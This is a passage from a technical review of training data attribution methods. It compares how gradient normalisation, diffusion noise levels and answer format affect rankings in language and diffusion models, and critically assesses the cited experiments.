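| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 12.2 | 21.9 | 95.6 | 17.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen, 464 million | 2.5 | 49.3 | 70.2 | 25.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen, 1.8 billion | 2.8 | 25.9 | 78.8 | 10.0 | 13.3 |

HAIF beats the best other method by 20.96 to 73.71 percentage points when the biography states the answer. When the model has to infer the answer, Liu and Yang report gains of 3.21 to 45.93 points. The second range excludes the smallest GPT-2, with 102 million parameters, on which HAIF tied with relative influence at 17.65%.

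Most of the improvement comes from scaling the tokens. The method succeeds 94.1% of the time on the largest GPT-2 even without the final scaling of the whole text. That final step adds 1.5 to 4 points on four of the models in the table and about 11 on the larger Qwen. Gradient cosine, which scales only the whole text, never gets above 12.2%. For these models, variation between tokens is a much bigger obstacle than variation between texts.

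However, not all of the success rates measure influence. When the smaller Qwen has to infer the answer, HAIF ranks the matching biography first 42% of the time, but retraining found that biography to be the most influential text far less often. Liu and Yang also acknowledge that a text search would do well when the biography states the answer.

In a third test, Liu and Yang trained on 100 passages of Chinese web text, each 256 tokens long, and used the same passages as test texts. Retraining had confirmed that each passage was the most influential one for itself. The large token gradients were mainly in the first few tokens, probably because the model has little context there.

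When the test text started at the first token, gradient cosine, relative influence and ordinary influence functions did about as well as HAIF. The training and test gradients then included the same large token gradients, which made the passage easy to match. But a model's answer usually follows a prompt, and when the test skipped the opening tokens to imitate this, accuracy fell for every method except HAIF.

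Scaling every token to the same length makes a comma that the model predicts almost perfectly count as much as a digit in a telephone number. The success rates suggest that this did little harm with short biographies. It could matter more in long documents, where most tokens are irrelevant to any one question.

### Noise levels in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Each training step adds noise to a picture at a level chosen at random, typically from 1,000 levels, and trains the model to predict that noise. The training objective averages over all levels, but each training step uses only one level per picture.

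Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, adapted TracIn to diffusion models. At each checkpoint, their score uses the training image's gradient at the noise level used in training, and the test image's gradient averaged over 50 evenly spaced noise levels. Two similar training images can therefore get very different scores if training happened to use different noise levels for them.

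In a model trained on 10,000 artworks, the gradient norm tended to be largest at high noise levels. The same picture could have a large or small gradient depending on the noise level, and the pictures with the largest and smallest norms looked unremarkable. For 50 random pictures at one checkpoint, Xie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 between a picture's rank by gradient norm and how close its noise level was to the level where its gradient peaks. In other models the peak was at different levels, and the pattern faded as training converged.

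They then picked 500 artworks with scores close to zero for one test picture and recomputed each score at the noise level that gave the largest gradient. These artworks rose an average of 4,287 places in a ranking of 10,000 by absolute score.

This shows that the ranking depends heavily on an arbitrary choice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the norm. Changing the noise level also changes the gradient's direction, and an artwork chosen for its near-zero score is likely to rise after almost any change. If the 500 artworks had started in the bottom 500 places and then been reranked at random, they would have risen about 4,750 places on average. Recomputing the scores at a randomly chosen noise level would be a useful comparison.

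Xie and colleagues' remedy is to scale the training gradient and each noise level's test gradient to length 1. They ranked the training pictures for 16 test pictures on each of four data sets and counted how many different training pictures appeared in the top-ten lists.

| Training data | Distinct pictures, raw | Distinct pictures, unit gradients |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 31.3% | 95.6% |
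| ArtBench-2 (artworks) | 29.3% | 81.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs) | 58.6% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72.5% | 85.6% |

For faces, about 50 different photographs filled the 160 places in the sixteen lists of ten under the raw score, and about 153 filled them under the scaled score. Many of the repeated photographs had noise levels close to the one at which their gradient is largest. In some cases, a large gradient at a single checkpoint was enough to rank a photograph near the top for most test pictures.

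The top-ranked pictures may be varied and still be the wrong ones, so Xie and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They trained a model on 5,000 photographs of aeroplanes and 200 handwritten zeros. Both scores ranked training zeros highly for test zeros, but the raw score also ranked them highly for test aeroplanes. On average, 84% of the top 200 pictures for a test aeroplane were aeroplanes under the raw score, and 95% after scaling.

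However, aeroplanes make up 96% of the training data, so a random ranking would do slightly better than either score. Scaling removed most of the zeros' unfair advantage, but the test can't show whether it found the right aeroplanes.

Scaling also brought a few aeroplanes into the lists for test zeros. To preserve useful differences between pictures, Xie and colleagues tried measuring every training picture's gradient at the same noise level and keeping only the variation in norm that remained. The results were not clearly better, so they stayed with unit gradients.

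The scaled score still gives useful self-influence values, unlike an ordinary gradient cosine, because the training and test gradients differ even for the same picture. The training gradient uses one noise level, while the test gradient averages over many. Sorting by scaled self-influence put 84.5% of the zeros in the top 200, compared with 88% for the raw score.

### Retraining with and without gradient size

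In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) retrained models to measure the effect of normalising. Their method, TID, uses the same noise levels and the same random noise for every picture, so no training picture can rank higher just because it was given a noisier level. TID also scales the gradients to unit length within each layer and adjusts them for curvature.

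The test relies on diffusion models producing nearly the same picture from the same starting noise after being retrained with random deletions. Liu and colleagues generated a set of pictures and found the top 2% of training pictures for each. They deleted all of these together, retrained the model from scratch and generated the pictures again. They then compared the changes with those from deleting the same number of random pictures. A score of 0.5 means the effects of the two kinds of deletion were indistinguishable, and 1 means they were perfectly separated.

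On CIFAR-10 they repeated the test with one feature of TID changed at a time.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| TID | 0.835 |
| Gradient sizes kept | 0.783 |
| Separate noise for each picture | 0.758 |
| Gradient of the training loss instead of the model's output | 0.757 |
| Residual and leverage included | 0.838 |

Keeping the gradient sizes lowered the score by 0.052. The standard error of TID's score over six runs is 0.027, so the drop is suggestive but not conclusive. Liu and colleagues explain that gradients are larger at high noise levels, so those levels dominate the total without scaling. This differs from the problem that Xie and colleagues found, because every picture here has the same noise levels. Noise therefore doesn't favor any picture, but a few high noise levels can still determine the whole ranking.

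Two other effects may contribute to the drop. TID scales each layer separately, so skipping this scaling also changes how much each layer counts. And if the unscaled rankings repeat the same pictures, combining them gives a shorter list of pictures to delete. Liu and colleagues delete the same number of random pictures for comparison, but deleting fewer pictures is less likely to change anything visibly, so part of the drop could come from this repetition.

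In classifiers, the residual is the main reason that a few badly fitted examples dominate raw rankings, but the last row of the table shows that leaving it out made almost no difference here. TID uses the gradient of the model's output, which doesn't contain the residual. The formula for deleting a picture includes the residual and a correction for leverage, but adding both back changed the score by only 0.003.

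Scaled gradients are not always the best choice, either. One alternative fine-tunes the model to forget each generated picture, then checks which training losses change. It scored 0.870 on CIFAR-10, but TID outperformed it on a collection of artworks and on captioned photographs.

### Rankings that follow the answer format

Even a ranking by cosine may match examples for unexpected reasons. LESS states that its gradients go beyond surface cues and identify data with the necessary reasoning skills. Kim and colleagues tested this kind of claim by varying the task and the answer format independently.

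They took questions from five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, reading, school mathematics, science and computer code. They wrote the answers in seven formats: two kinds of true-or-false answer, four kinds of multiple choice, and JSON (a format for structured data). This gave 35 data sets, and they used 64 examples from each. They computed gradients of the loss on the answer tokens alone and left out the parameters that represent individual tokens, so that examples would not match just because they shared vocabulary.

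Gradients of single examples are noisy, so even examples from the same data set may have a low average cosine. Kim and colleagues therefore adjust the average cosine $\hat c(A,B)$ between two data sets:

$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}},$$

where $c_A$ is the average cosine between different examples within $A$. If each gradient consists of a direction that the whole data set shares plus independent noise, this formula recovers the cosine between the two shared directions.

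Across eight models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, pairs of data sets with different tasks but the same answer format had an adjusted cosine of about 0.4. The adjusted cosine was about 0 for pairs with the same task but different kinds of format, and averaged −0.001 for pairs that shared neither. Sharing a task therefore made no detectable difference when the kind of format differed. The pattern held from early in pretraining to the finished chat model.

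Content still matters when the format is the same. A data set's adjusted cosine with itself is 1 by construction, and changing the task while keeping the format lowers it to about 0.4. That drop could reflect the task or another difference between benchmarks, such as the style of the questions. The adjusted cosines describe the average directions of data sets, not single examples. If the average cosine within each data set is 0.1, for example, an adjusted cosine of 0.4 corresponds to an average of only 0.04 between individual examples from the two data sets.

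Kim and colleagues then examined the 13,533 examples that LESS selected for each of three benchmarks from a pool of about 270,000. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. For BBH, a set of reasoning problems, step-by-step solutions were 2.4 times as common, and for TydiQA, which asks for short factual answers, short answers were 1.9 times as common.

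Letter answers make up only about 3% of the MMLU selection, although this is 3.7 times their 0.9% share of the pool. That is roughly 450 examples, compared with about 120 in a random selection. The drop in long free-form answers affected far more examples, since these make up 68% of the pool but only about 14% of the selection. Using cosines removes the effect of length on the norm, but short answers can still have gradients that point in similar directions.

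The scores may still be correct. Training on letter answers may well lower the loss on other letter answers, whatever the subject, because the model learns to reply with a single letter. Kim and colleagues accept that data in the matching format often improves benchmark results. They reject only the interpretation that high gradient similarity identifies a shared skill. They did not retrain models to measure how much of the benefit came from format and how much from content.

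A different test loss could reduce the effect of format. For a multiple-choice question, one could use the difference between the losses on the right letter and a wrong one. Learning to answer with a letter lowers both losses, so its effect largely cancels in the difference. Sindlinger and colleagues similarly compared a correct sentence with a nearly identical incorrect one.

To find the text that states a fact, searching for shared words may work as well as using gradients. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tyler Chang and others, who developed a gradient method called TrackStar, as evidence that word matching remains competitive for this task.

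### How far different methods agree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compares twelve methods for ranking training texts, using five tasks and seven fine-tuned language models. Four methods use raw or adjusted gradients. The others use the model's internal states, embeddings from separate models, or shared words.

Methods of the same kind largely agreed on which training texts resemble one another, but only moderately on how to rank them for a given test text. For example, raw and unit-length gradients point in the same directions but can rank texts differently.

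Different kinds of methods agreed little with each other. The level of agreement varied by task but was stable across models. The examples they agreed on often shared words or features with the prompt.

Earlier studies nevertheless found that different kinds of methods do about equally well in practical tests. The paper suggests this may be because the methods agree on which of two texts matters more even when their full rankings differ. It tests this by drawing random pairs of training texts and using one method's scores to predict which text in each pair another method ranks higher. But random pairs rarely include the top-ranked texts, which are the ones a reader sees. With 10,000 training texts, only about one pair in 500 contains a text from a given top ten, so two methods could agree on nearly all the pairs and still show the reader entirely different examples.
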